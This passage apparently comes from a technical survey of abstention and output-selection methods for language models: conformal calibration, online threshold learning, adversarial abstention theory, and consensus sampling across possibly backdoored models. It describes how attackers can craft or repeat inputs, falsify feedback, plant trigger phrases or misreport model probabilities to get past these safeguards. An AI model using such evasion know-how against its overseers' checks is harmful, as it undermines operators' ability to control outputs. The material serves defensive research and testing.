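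Operators sometimes cause drift themselves by changing a model's settings. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, calibrated eight small models to return sets of answer options that should contain the correct one 90 percent of the time. On a multiple-choice benchmark, 90.2 percent of sets contained it when the settings matched those used in calibration. When the sampling temperature or the numerical precision of the weights differed, the average was 63.9 percent. Other models and benchmarks showed milder effects, and sometimes the sets contained the answer more often than required. If the settings must vary, the builder can calibrate for each combination and use the most cautious threshold. *ConformalGuard* (2026) recommends freezing the complete scorer before calibration and recalibrating after any change to the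 model or prompt.

Some drift can be detected without labels, because the answer rate and the score distribution should change only by chance. If the system answered 60 percent of inputs during a large calibration run, chance will usually move the rate by no more than about three points over 1,000 new inputs. A fall to 50 percent means something has changed. But a steady answer rate is weak evidence of safety, since the scorer may be giving high scores to a new kind of error.

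Detecting that requires labels for a random sample of released answers. With a 5 percent target, an operator who checks 200 answers should expect about ten errors. An alarm triggered by 16 or more errors would go off 4.4 percent of the time if the true rate is still 5 percent, and 86 percent of the time if it has doubled. With monthly checks, the chance of at least one false alarm a year would be 42 percent, so the operator may want to confirm an alarm with a second sample before changing anything.

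If the drift is real, the operator should recalibrate on recent inputs. This leaves fewer usable labels, which lowers the number of errors allowed. The new guarantee still assumes that the next inputs will resemble the recent ones. Methods that keep adjusting the threshold to arbitrary sequences of inputs don't make this assumption.

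## What holds when an adversary chooses the inputs

Suppose a scorer badly overrates wrong answers on 1 percent of inputs and is accurate on the rest. If inputs come from a fixed distribution, the system fails on about one input in 100. But an attacker who finds one of the bad inputs can submit it repeatedly, and the system will fail every time. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues point out that the same attack works against any classifier with even one error (*Beyond Perturbations*, 2020).

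A conformal guarantee does not stop an adversary from choosing inputs that cause errors, because it limits errors only on average over inputs from one distribution. A low error rate slows down an attacker who searches at random, since finding a bad input takes about 100 tries at a 1 percent error rate and 1,000 at 0.1 percent. It gives no protection once the attacker has found a bad input or learned how to construct one.

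### One input or a whole sequence

Theorists call an attacker adaptive if it can submit many inputs, see which ones the system answers, and choose each new input accordingly. An oblivious attacker fixes its whole sequence of inputs in advance. An attacker who submits only one input has to rely on what is already known about the system.

A system can react to a repeated attack, for example by abstaining more often, only if it receives feedback on whether its answers were right. But the attacker can then exploit that reaction to influence how the system treats everyone else.

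### Guarantees that hold for every input

Conformal guarantees rely on randomness in which inputs arrive, and an attacker who chooses the inputs removes it. Several guarantees from earlier sections need only randomness that the builder controls, such as the sampling of candidates or the choice of raters. These guarantees still hold for each input separately, but the attacker can search for inputs on which they allow a bad result.

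| Guarantee | Required randomness | What an attacker can worsen |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilization's limit on expected cost | Sampling of candidates | The base model's failure rate on the chosen input |
| InferenceTimePessimism's limit on regret | Sampling of candidates | Base-model coverage and the scorer's average error on that input |
| Lower confidence bound on an average rating | Choice of raters | The spread of the ratings and any error the raters share |
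| Conformal limit on the error rate | Choice of inputs | The error rate itself, up to 100 percent |

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 is guaranteed to fail at most ten times as often as the base model. If an attacker finds a prompt on which the base model fails 5 percent of the time, the quantilizer can fail on that prompt up to 50 percent of the time. The guarantee still holds, but a builder who measured failures only on ordinary prompts will not know how high this limit is.

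These limits also cover only a single attempt. If the system draws new candidates for every request, an attacker with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt will probably succeed within 100 attempts. The builder can prevent new draws for an identical input by storing the first output and returning it each time, but an attacker can reword the input, so the builder should also cap attempts per user.

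### Learning a threshold from user feedback

Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, adjust the abstention threshold while the system is in use. Their algorithm, ExAUL, needs no calibration set and makes no assumption about where the inputs come from. Each of T rounds has five steps:

1. The adversary picks a question and its correct answer, possibly in response to everything that has happened so far.
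2. The system draws a threshold at random from a grid between 0 and 1. The experiments use 1,000 values, all equally likely at first.
3. The system generates an answer and a confidence score. It gives the answer if the score reaches the threshold, and otherwise says that it doesn't know.
4. If the system answers, the user gives a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The system never sees the correct answer.
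5. The algorithm updates the probability of each threshold.

The adversary may know the past decisions but not the current random draw.

The update assigns each threshold a loss based on the decision it would have produced. Up to a scale factor, the loss is 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong answer, and α + 1/√T for an abstention, where α is the target for selective risk and T is the number of rounds. With α = 0.05 and 30,000 rounds, the loss for abstaining is 0.056, so answering has a lower expected loss only if the chance of an error is below 5.6 percent.

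The algorithm can use one thumbs-down to evaluate many thresholds. Suppose an answer scores 0.6, the system draws a threshold of 0.5, and the answer is wrong. Every threshold up to 0.6 would have released the same answer, so the algorithm penalizes all of them. If the system had drawn 0.8, it would have abstained, and the algorithm would have penalized only the thresholds above 0.6.

The algorithm therefore updates only one side of the score in each round. To compensate, it divides the charge by the total probability of the thresholds on that side plus a small constant, which prevents extreme values. It then multiplies each threshold's weight by exp(−η × charge), where η is a small learning rate. A standard bandit algorithm learns only about the option it tried, so it would update just one threshold per round. With 1,000 thresholds, its regret bound is about √1,000, or 32, times as large.

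### The bounds on errors and on needless abstention

Regret here is the algorithm's total charge minus that of the best single threshold in hindsight. With m thresholds and probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most

B = (1 + 1/√T) · [4√(T ln m) + (1 + √(T/ln m)) · ln(2/δ)].

For 30,000 rounds, 1,000 thresholds and δ = 0.05, B is about 2,080 wrong answers.

The limit on selective risk follows from a comparison with the strictest threshold, which always abstains and pays α + 1/√T in every round:

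errors + (α + 1/√T) · abstentions ≤ (α + 1/√T) · T + B.

Since every round ends in an answer or an abstention, this simplifies to

errors ≤ α · answers + answers/√T + B.

The first term is the target, and the other two are the permitted excess. If the system answers all 30,000 questions with a 5 percent target, the bound is 1,500 + 173 + 2,080 = 3,753 errors, or 12.5 percent. If it answers only half of them, the bound on selective risk is 19.4 percent. The excess shrinks as 1/√T, so a system that answers everything needs about 1.7 million rounds to reduce it to one percentage point.

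The regret bound also limits needless abstention, but only weakly. If some threshold would have answered every question correctly, at a total charge of zero, the number of abstentions is at most B/(α + 1/√T). With a target α of 5 percent and T = 30,000 rounds, this limit is about 37,000, which is more than the number of questions. After a million rounds, it is 23 percent of the questions.

The charges also lead to more abstention than the target requires. Suppose 90 percent of questions have high scores and an error rate of 1 percent, and the rest have low scores and an error rate of 20 percent. Answering everything would give an error rate of 2.9 percent, which is within a 5 percent target. The best threshold still withholds the low-scoring answers, because their error rate is above 5.6 percent.

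The bound holds for any sequence of scores, which is a practical advantage over ordinary calibration. The generator can be a complete Best-of-N procedure, and the builder can change N or the penalty weight during use without starting again.

### An average that protects no single input

ExAUL's guarantee applies to the average error rate over the whole sequence. With a 5 percent target, a system could give 9,500 correct answers, then 500 wrong ones in a row, and still meet the target. Those 500 errors could all go to the same user, or they could be the most harmful ones the system can make.

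The algorithm also cannot learn to refuse a particular question, because it uses the question only through the confidence score. If an attacker keeps submitting a question whose wrong answer scores 0.99, the algorithm can respond only by raising the threshold for everyone. Suppose the attacker supplies a tenth of all questions, each with a wrong answer that outscores the correct answers given to honest users. Answering honest users then means answering the attacker too, for an average loss of at least 0.1 per round. Abstaining has a loss of 0.056, so the best threshold is one at which the algorithm refuses everyone. The regret bound does not protect honest users, because it compares the algorithm with that threshold.

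A similar problem arose without an attacker when GPT-5.4 answered questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Of its answers, 44.5 percent had the maximum confidence score, and 14.8 percent of those were wrong. No threshold can separate answers with equal scores. For target error rates below 14.8 percent, Lee and colleagues found that ExAUL moved towards abstaining on every question, and that the error rate among the few answers it still gave exceeded the target.

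The guarantee also applies to the error rate measured from the feedback, not the true error rate. An attacker who approves wrong answers hides those errors from the algorithm, and one who rejects correct answers makes it abstain more. In the experiments, randomly flipping up to 20 percent of the feedback left the true selective risk at most 2.9 percentage points above the 20 percent target. Deliberately false feedback would probably do more harm, because the attacker can choose which answers to misreport.

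### The experiments

Lee and colleagues used GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The confidence score measured how well five sampled answers supported the answer given. GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, supplied the feedback and agreed with human annotators on 92 percent of about 4,300 answers. The table gives the selective risk, in percent, over 30,000 search queries in random order, with a target risk of 20 percent.

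| Rule | GPT-5.4 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Never abstain | 28.2 | 44.8 |
| Standard bandit algorithm | 24.6 | 34.4 |
| ExAUL | 18.1 | 19.9 |
| Similar algorithm that sees the correct answers | 16.6 | 17.2 |

With both models, ExAUL met the target and the standard algorithm did not. ExAUL also did better when the questions changed partway from trivia to the harder search queries.

Streams with lopsided mixtures of search queries and trivia show that a bound on average risk guarantees little for any group of users. With a 10 percent target and 60,000 questions, GPT-5.4's selective risk was 7.0 percent when a fifth of the questions were search queries and 13.8 percent when four-fifths were. The second figure exceeds the target by 3.8 points, which is within the bound. Across the mixtures and both models, selective risk was about 16 to 21 percent on search queries and 5 to 7 percent on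 trivia. People who asked search queries, the harder kind of question, therefore faced around twice the target rate even when the overall average met the target.

In the adversarial test, GPT-5.4-mini played the attacker. It saw the system's past decisions and picked each new question from a list, trying to make the system give wrong answers and withhold correct ones. At first it chose only hard questions, and the system became more cautious. It then mixed in easy questions on which the system had low confidence. Selective risk stayed below the 20 percent target over 15,000 rounds.

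This attack was mild because the attacker could not write its own questions and did not know the algorithm or the scoring method. The bound would have allowed an error rate of about 31 percent over a run of this length if the system had answered everything, so a stronger attacker might have done considerably more damage. Practical attack tests are needed to find out whether an attacker can craft questions that produce confident wrong answers.

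### When a single mistake can cost any amount

ExAUL limits the number of errors without accounting for their severity. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies a system whose losses have no limit. In each round, the system receives an input and either abstains, which earns 0, or commits to its usual action, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. It observes a noisy reward only when it commits. The paper assumes that inputs are drawn independently from one distribution, so it doesn't cover inputs chosen by an adversary, but it shows how much caution even ordinary inputs can require.

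An input is a point in n-dimensional space, and its distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar it is. Committing earns a positive reward at the origin, and the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. Committing at distance d can therefore lose at most L·d.

The first theorem concerns systems that always commit in the first round, as many bandit algorithms do because they begin by trying every option. Suppose half of all inputs lie beyond distance 2, a quarter beyond 4, an eighth beyond 8 and so on, and committing at distance d earns 1 − d. The first commit then loses at most 1 half the time, but its expected loss is infinite. The quarter of inputs between 2 and 4 adds at least 0.5 to the average distance, the eighth between 4 and 8 adds at least another 0.5, and every further doubling of the distance does the same.

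The theorem holds only for distributions like this one, in which the average distance is infinite. If distances are normally distributed, the expected loss from the first commit is finite, though it may still be too large to accept. In practice, the system should check how unfamiliar an input is before trying anything.

The second theorem shows that caution does not always keep regret from growing in proportion to T, the number of rounds. Suppose every input lies at distance T. Committing might always earn 1 or always lose LT − 1, and the system can find out which only by committing. With L = 1 and T = 1,000, one commit loses 999 in the bad case, and never committing forgoes 1,000 in the good case. If the two cases are equally likely, expected regret is at least about 500, whatever algorithm the system uses.

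Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut propose an algorithm with a trusted region:

1. Draw a ball around the origin with radius ln T, and divide it into small cubes with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)).
2. Abstain on every input outside these cubes.
3. For each cube, average the rewards observed so far and add a margin for noise and for variation within the cube. If the total is below zero, abstain in that cube from then on. Otherwise commit.

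Within the trusted region this rule is optimistic, because it adds the uncertainty that a pessimistic score would subtract. It can risk mistakes there and learn from them because the region limits the loss from each one. With a million rounds, L = 1 and only a few dimensions, the worst single loss is about 14.

Expected regret is at most of order

(L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(distance ≥ ln T),

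where σ measures the noise in the rewards. The first term covers learning inside the region, and the second covers the rewards forgone outside it. For any fixed distribution, average regret per round eventually falls to zero, but this can take very long. A system that always abstains has a regret of at most T. Even with one dimension and L + σ² = 1, the first term exceeds T until about 25 million rounds, before counting constants. More dimensions make it much worse, and numerical representations of text usually have hundreds or thousands.

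The algorithm also needs to know L, σ and the number of rounds, though standard methods remove the last requirement. Liaw and Plaut leave worst-case input sequences to future work. An attacker could exploit the assumption that similar inputs lead to similar rewards. For example, changing a transfer from 100 euros to 100,000 barely alters the text of a request but greatly raises the loss if the request is fraudulent.

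### Seeing the whole batch before answering

Another line of theory lets the attacker choose any inputs but does not penalize abstaining on them. It covers yes-or-no questions whose correct answers follow a fixed rule from a known class. The class has a VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. For example, d is 1 for cutoffs on a line and 2 for intervals.

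Goldwasser and colleagues use intervals to explain why the system must be able to abstain and must see the test inputs before deciding when to do so. Suppose the answer is "yes" inside some unknown interval, and 1,000 training examples are all "no". The interval could then be in any of the 1,001 gaps between or beside the examples. A system that fixes its answers before seeing the test inputs must either abstain on every gap or risk an adversary choosing inputs from a gap where it answers.

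If the system first sees all 1,000 test inputs, without their labels, it can reject only the gaps that contain more than 50 of them and answer "no" elsewhere. Because the interval lies in a single gap, the system makes at most 50 errors, a rate of 5 percent, even if the attacker knows all the training data. At most 19 gaps can contain more than 50 test inputs, and the 19 widest gaps together cover about 9 percent of ordinary inputs on average.

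Their algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to any class with a finite d:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled examples.
2. Search the class for a rival that agrees with it on every training example but disagrees on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs.
3. Reject every input on which the two disagree. Repeat the search on the remaining inputs until it finds no rival.

If the classifier were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the inputs, the true rule would be a rival and the search would continue, so the final error rate is at most ε. Rejectron never rejects a training example, so it rarely rejects new inputs from the same distribution. An attacker who repeats one bad input 1,000 times creates the kind of large group that the search is designed to find.

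With n training examples and n test inputs, the error rate and the rate of false rejections are each at most about √(2d · log₂(2n)/n). For d = 10, this bound is 17 percent when n is 10,000 and 2 percent when n is a million. In general, no algorithm can do better than order √(d/n). *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) credits Goldwasser and colleagues with proving that guarantees of this kind need unlabelled test inputs.

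A chat system has to answer immediately, so it cannot wait for a full batch of inputs. Its operator could still run a similar search over each day's inputs for clusters on which two equally well-supported scorers disagree. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest such daily reviews for image filters.

### Inputs that arrive one at a time

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) removes the need for a batch. Some inputs come from a fixed distribution, and the adversary can insert any number of others. The system sees the correct label after each round but never learns which inputs the adversary inserted. Every wrong answer counts against it, but an abstention counts only when the input came from the fixed distribution.

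A simple example shows how much abstention helps. Suppose the answer is "yes" for numbers above an unknown cutoff between 0 and 1. If the system must answer every question, the adversary can always ask about the midpoint of the range where the cutoff might still lie. Either answer could be wrong, so the system can be wrong in every round.

Now suppose that the system can abstain, that ordinary inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that there are a million rounds. While the possible range for the cutoff is wider than one millionth, the system gives the answer that fits the longer part of the range. Each error at least halves the range, so the system makes at most 20 errors. Once the range is narrower than one millionth, the system abstains on every input inside it, and fewer than one ordinary input is expected to fall there. Both limits hold no matter how many inputs the adversary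 inserts.

For a general class and a known distribution of ordinary inputs, Goel and colleagues bound the total number of errors and false abstentions at order d² ln T. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) improves this to at most d · ln(1 + T)/ln(4/3) errors and an expected two false abstentions, even against an adaptive adversary. With d = 10 and a million rounds, that is at most 480 errors.

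Not knowing the distribution makes the problem much harder. Goel and colleagues solved only some special cases, and the thesis *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) presents corrections to their argument. Blanchard and colleagues give a general answer for oblivious adversaries. Errors and false abstentions can both be kept to order √(dT), or about 3,200 when d = 10 and T is a million rounds, but reducing one increases the other. They prove that no algorithm has a fundamentally better trade-off. The result holds even if the system doesn't see the correct label after abstaining.

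Against adaptive adversaries, the guarantee covers only some classes and is much weaker at realistic sizes. For linear classifiers with p features, it includes a term of order p⁵(ln T)⁵, where T is the number of rounds. With ten features and a million rounds, that term is about 50 billion, which makes the guarantee vacuous.

### How far these results are from language models

The positive results fail without certain assumptions. Without abstention, an adversary can defeat even a system that only has to learn one cutoff. If no ordinary inputs arrive, a system can get a perfect score by always abstaining, so a guarantee means little. With neither a batch nor labels, the system cannot detect that one bad input keeps returning. When losses are unlimited, it also needs a way to estimate danger before acting. Liaw and Plaut use the distance from familiar inputs.

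Language models satisfy few of these assumptions. The class of rules must be small enough to learn and must contain the true rule. A neural network with a billion weights usually has a VC dimension, d, on the order of a billion or more. At d = 1 billion, Rejectron's bound reaches 10 percent only with about 9 trillion labelled examples. A threshold on one score has d = 1, but no threshold will match true quality exactly. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best rule in the class is wrong on 1 percent of both ordinary and test inputs, no algorithm can guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections below the order of √0.01, or 10 percent.

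Reliable labels are also hard to get. Most users never report whether an answer was right, and an attacker can report falsely. Experts may also disagree about the correct label, but the theory assumes each question has one fixed answer.

A builder can apply the theory to a selection rule by asking whether the selected output is acceptable. But an attacker who chooses the input then affects the candidates and their scores as well as the question. The theory also assumes that abstaining on a hostile input does no harm, which is false if the attacker wants to stop the system from working.

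None of these results covers hostile inputs and unlimited losses together. A guarantee of at most 480 errors in a million rounds could be excellent for a spam filter but unacceptable for an agent that can move money. For actions like moving money, the builder has to limit the possible damage directly, for example by capping the size of payments or requiring a person to approve them.

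## Selecting across several models when some may be compromised

The selection rules so far draw their candidates from one base model. If someone has tampered with that model's training so that it often writes insecure code, a limit such as quantilization gives no protection. A scorer may not help either, since some flaws can't be detected from the output. But a builder with access to several models may have good reason to think most are safe, without knowing which.

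*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a rule for selecting an output when some of the models may be compromised. A language model can compute the probability that it would have written any given text, and the rule uses these probabilities to favour outputs that enough of the models could plausibly have written.

### The algorithm

The builder has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe. In this section, R is the maximum number of attempts, rather than the quality score it was in earlier sections.

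1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to this output.
3. Accept the output with probability equal to the average of its s smallest probabilities divided by the average of all k.
4. If the output fails, start again. After R failures, abstain.

Suppose there are three models and four possible outputs, one of which, u, is bad. The third model is compromised. In this example, s = 2 and R = 3.

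| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average of all three | Average of two smallest | Chance of acceptance | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 67% | 34.8% |
| b | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.150 | 64% | 26.1% |
| c | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.160 | 0.145 | 91% | 25.2% |
| u | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.307 | 0.010 | 3% | 1.7% |

A randomly chosen model would return u 31 percent of the time. Consensus sampling returns it 1.7 percent of the time and abstains on 12 percent of calls, so its selective risk is 2.0 percent.

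### Why the risk is bounded

The chance of drawing a particular output in one attempt is the average of its k probabilities. Multiplying this by the chance of acceptance cancels that average, so one attempt returns the output with a probability equal to the average of its s smallest probabilities. That is never more than its average probability under any particular group of s models, including the s safest. Adding up over all bad outputs shows that one attempt returns a bad output no more often than the s safest models do on average. The system makes at most R attempts, so

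risk ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models.

In the example, the bound is 3 × 1 percent, or 3 percent. The argument works for any input, including one chosen by an attacker, and for any set of bad outputs, so the builder doesn't have to define what counts as bad.

Kalai and colleagues also describe an equivalent procedure in which the safe models draw R outputs and the compromised models can influence only which of these, if any, the system returns. This is like Best-of-N with N = R and a hostile scorer, except that the candidates come from the safe models. The compromised models' influence is at most log₂(R + 1) bits per call, which is 2 bits for R = 3.

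In the example, the third model can do little more damage than it already does. If it put all its probability on u, the system would return u 1.8 percent of the time and abstain 16 percent of the time.

The assumption about s matters much more. If model 2 were compromised in the same way as model 3, the system would return u 75 percent of the time. Setting s = 1 requires only one safe model, but it lets any model block an output by giving it zero probability. Model 3 does this to a and b, so the system could never return them and would abstain on 70 percent of calls. It would also return u 2.7 percent of the time, more often than with s = 2, because it would make more attempts.

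The proof also requires that each model's outputs match its stated probabilities. If model 3 always wrote u but reported a probability of 0 for u and 1 for c, one attempt would return u about 25 percent of the time instead of at most 1 percent. Checking that the reported probabilities sum to 1 would not reveal the problem. The builder should therefore take each model's next-token probabilities and sample from them without relying on the model to do it.

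### How often the system abstains

Let Z be the probability that one attempt succeeds. Summing the "average of two smallest" column gives Z = 0.505. The system abstains if all R attempts fail, which happens with probability (1 − Z)^R. With R = 3, this is 0.495³, or about 0.12.

Z depends on how much the models overlap. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of their two probabilities for each output. Identical models have an overlap of 1, and models that never produce the same output have an overlap of 0. Models 1 and 2 have an overlap of 0.90.

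When k = 3 and s = 2, the chance of abstaining after R attempts is at most (1 − overlap/2)^R, where the overlap is between the two safe models. This bound holds whatever the compromised model outputs. Kalai and colleagues prove a similar bound whenever more than half of the models are safe. With an overlap of 0.2, up to 90 percent of attempts fail, so the builder must allow 29 attempts to guarantee abstaining on less than 5 percent of calls. That raises the risk bound to 29 times the safe models' average risk.

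This trade-off is the best possible in the worst case. If another rule abstains no more often, its risk can be a larger multiple of the safe models' risk for some choice of which s models are safe.

### Overlap between real models

Consensus sampling builds on a method from *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) for preventing a model from copying protected works. The method splits the training data in two so that each protected work is in only one half, trains a model on each half, and samples each output in proportion to the smaller of the two models' probabilities for it. A model that has never seen a work is very unlikely to reproduce it, so the combined model is too. This method corresponds to s = 1 in consensus sampling.

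The method was tested on pairs of small language models trained on separate parts of a web text collection. Combining the models did not make predictions worse. For the larger pair, with 350 million parameters per model, average prediction loss fell slightly, from 3.20 to 3.16. The reported figures imply that the next-token predictions of these two models overlap by roughly 80 to 85 percent, and those of the 125-million-parameter models by 60 to 70 percent, depending on the base of the logarithm.

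Small differences on each token can add up over a long text. If two models overlapped by 80 percent on each of 100 tokens, multiplying the per-token overlaps would give about 2 in 10 billion for the whole text. That estimate is too low, because tokens that one model favours can offset tokens that the other favours. Models also adapt to the text so far, so two models with different punctuation habits may both continue the style already in use. Vyas and colleagues measured overlap only for single tokens, so their experiment does not show how low it is for whole texts.

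Kalai and colleagues consider low overlap between models a crucial limitation of their method. If two of three models are safe, those two need an overlap of about 0.14 percent on the complete output to guarantee that the method answers at least half of the time within 1,000 attempts. The bound on the method's risk is then 1,000 times the average risk of the two safe models.

An experiment with images suggests that such methods can work better than their guarantees require. Vyas and colleagues added many copies of two images to a training set, so that the copies made up about 2 percent of it. They used a related rule that rejects an output if the full model gives it a much higher probability than either of two models trained on half the data each. The rule rejected 3.5 percent of the samples, and none of the 2,000 images it returned was a copy. The formal bound was far looser, allowing an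 image to be up to 2^501 times as likely as under a model that had never seen it.

Overlap is easier to achieve when the output is short and tightly specified, such as a yes-or-no decision, a chemical formula, or an agent's choice from a short list of actions. For longer texts, Kalai and colleagues suggest, as future research, that large models could supply short hints to a small, trusted model, which would then write the output. The large models could also check the finished text.

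When a model reasons at length before answering, the probability of an answer is the sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it, which is impractical to compute. Treating the reasoning as part of the output avoids the sum but makes the overlap between models much smaller.

### Shared weaknesses, cost and repeated use

As with quantilization, the bound is useful only if the risk it multiplies is tiny. In a talk also called *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai (2025) points out that the bound is little help for models that attackers can trick into harmful answers perhaps 5 percent of the time. The method suits harms that a safe model would almost never cause by accident, such as a planted vulnerability.

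For a hidden trigger phrase to work, an attacker has to plant it in more than k − s of the models. But some jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, work on many models at once. If every model gives the same harmful answer, consensus sampling will return it. Training the models differently makes shared failures less likely, as with ensembles of reward models, but it also tends to reduce the overlap between their outputs.

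Each attempt requires one generation and one probability calculation for each of the k models. With three models and 29 attempts, one answer can require up to 29 generations and 87 probability calculations. Computing the probability of an existing text is faster than generating it, but the builder needs access to the probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

Like the limits in the previous section, the guarantee covers only one call, so the risk adds up over repeated calls. If the safe models' risk is one in a billion per call and R is 30, the chance of any bad output in a million calls is at most 3 percent.

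Combining answers can cause harm even when each answer meets the guarantee. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves this for the related copyright guarantee. He constructs a model that satisfies it on every prompt but lets a user recover a protected work word for word through a fixed series of prompts. The guarantee for consensus sampling also does not cover harms that arise only when several outputs are combined.

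### Agreement instead of quality

Unlike best-of-N, consensus sampling does not select for quality. If u were an excellent proof that only model 3 could produce, the calculation would be the same, and the system would reject it 97 percent of the time it came up. Kalai and colleagues consider this loss unavoidable, because a model that is much better than the others could also be the malicious one. Their example is a random-number generator that the US standards agency NIST approved and that later turned out to contain a backdoor.

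Other methods choose one model's answer for its quality. In Jo (2025), *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, some models write answers and others judge them, and the system combines the scores to limit the influence of malicious judges. For example, if two honest judges give an answer 6 and 7 and a malicious judge gives it 10, the median is 7, while the mean is 7.7. *RoPoLL* (2026) proves guarantees for combining the scores of small panels of language-model judges, but leaves correlation between judges to future work. In Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, models exchange answers, filter out unreliable ones and revise their own.

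These methods work with models that do not reveal their probabilities, but they can catch only flaws that a judge can recognize. Consensus sampling suits flaws that a judge might miss.

A builder can also combine the two criteria by running consensus sampling N times and returning the answer with the highest score. The risk is then at most N × R times the safe models' average risk, even if the scorer gives bad outputs the highest scores. Five runs would raise the bound in the example from 3 to 15 percent.

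### Reliable Consensus Sampling

Cui, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, object that consensus sampling abstains too often to be useful. They argue that a system for tasks such as mathematics or medical diagnosis must give an answer. They also point out that compromised models can make good outputs less likely to pass by giving them very low probabilities, and that the limit on how often the method abstains no longer holds once half of the models are compromised.

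The alternative, Reliable Consensus Sampling, never abstains. It makes the same R attempts but saves each rejected output along with its chance of acceptance. If all attempts fail, it takes up to s of the saved outputs, choosing those with the highest chances of acceptance. It then adds up the k − s largest probabilities for each one and returns the output with the highest total.

This last step is meant to stop compromised models from blocking good outputs, but it can also select a bad output to which those models give a high probability. In the example, k − s is 1, so the fallback picks the output with the highest probability from any one model. If at least two of the three rejected outputs were u, then u is among the two saved outputs the fallback considers, and it is picked because its probability is 0.90. The system therefore returns u 9.6 percent of the time, compared with 1.7 percent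 for consensus sampling.

The guarantee is also weaker. Cui and colleagues prove that

risk ≤ R × average risk of the safe models + (1 − Z)^R × ρ,

where ρ is the chance that the fallback returns a bad output. The second term does not shrink when the safe models become safer. If models 1 and 2 gave u a probability of zero and moved the 0.01 to c, consensus sampling would never return u, but Reliable Consensus Sampling would still do so 8 percent of the time.

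They treat the second term as negligible because it falls exponentially as R grows, which is reasonable when Z is large. At Z = 0.505, the chance of reaching the fallback after twenty attempts is less than one in a million. But if Z is one in a million, as it could be for long texts, that chance is still 99.9 percent after 1,000 attempts.

Cui and colleagues compared the rules in simulations. They based the safe models' probabilities on three Qwen models' outputs for two sets of harmful requests, and altered these probabilities to represent compromised models. The table shows where the returned outputs came from, as percentages of all calls. The figures for compromised models are 100% minus the reported percentages for safe outputs and abstentions.

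| Setting | Consensus sampling: safe models | Compromised models | Abstained | Reliable Consensus Sampling: safe models | Compromised models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half compromised | 20.4 | 7.8 | 71.8 | 82.9 | 17.1 |
| Half compromised | 15.8 | 11.7 | 72.5 | 81.5 | 18.5 |
| Compromised models collude | 1.5 | 15.6 | 83.0 | 67.9 | 32.1 |

The paper's main measure is the share of calls that return an output from a safe model, so an abstention counts as a failure. Reliable Consensus Sampling does far better on this measure, but it also returns outputs from compromised models about twice as often in two of the three settings. Among the calls it answers, a smaller share return outputs from compromised models. When fewer than half of the models are compromised, that share is 17 percent rather than 28 percent.

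However, none of these figures measures harm. Output c in the example is harmless, but the simulation would count it as unsafe if it came from model 3. The guarantee for consensus sampling is about the output the system returns, regardless of which model wrote it, so these results do not test that guarantee.

Two extensions address some of the added risk. One flips a coin after R failures to decide whether to abstain or use the fallback, which would lower the chance of returning u in the example to 5.7 percent. The other excludes the model that gave the highest probability to an output later found to be unsafe. In the simulations, the models it identified were compromised about 90 percent of the time, but it cannot respond to flaws that nobody detects.

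If a system must always answer, a safer fallback is a fixed reply or a model the builder has particular reason to trust. Falling back on model 1 in the example would output u about 1.9 percent of the time, only slightly more often than with abstention. Unlike consensus sampling, this fallback requires knowing that model 1 is safe.

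## Testing a selection rule, including under attack

Suppose a finished system generates 32 candidates per input, ranks them by a pessimistic score and abstains when the best one falls below a threshold. A tester needs inputs that nobody used to choose N, the penalty weight λ or the threshold, and a judge of true quality that plays no part in the selection. The judge should ideally be a person, and otherwise a model with different training.

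### The procedure

1. Generate many more candidates than the system uses, for example 512 per input, and save them with their scores. Plot the average true quality of the selected output for each N up to 512, next to its average score.
2. Vary λ from zero up to a value that clearly lowers quality, at both N = 32 and N = 512.
3. At the deployed settings, report the mean outcome, the average over the worst 5 percent of inputs, the selective risk and the answer rate together.
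4. If a model does the judging, have people check a sample of its labels.
5. Repeat these steps with unfamiliar inputs, such as harder questions or another language.
6. Repeat them with an attacker who knows the scorer, λ and the threshold, and who tries both to obtain bad outputs and to make the system abstain.

The first step takes about seven labels per input, on average, to cover every N up to 512, because the leader changes only about six times if the candidates arrive one at a time.

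Testing at large values of N shows how close the system is to a decline in quality. If quality peaks at N = 40, slightly harder inputs could move the peak below 32. The size of the decline also varies with the type of question. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, it was about twice as large on BIG-Bench Hard as on grade-school math.

The attacker has to know the rule because weaker attacks can make a poor defence look good. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and against instructions hidden in material a model reads. It adapted its attacks to each defence, and most of the defences then failed more than 90 percent of the time. The original papers had reported failure rates near zero.

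### What each failure looks like

| Result | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The score rises with N while true quality falls | Selection favours overrated candidates | Lower N, or choose less strictly by score |
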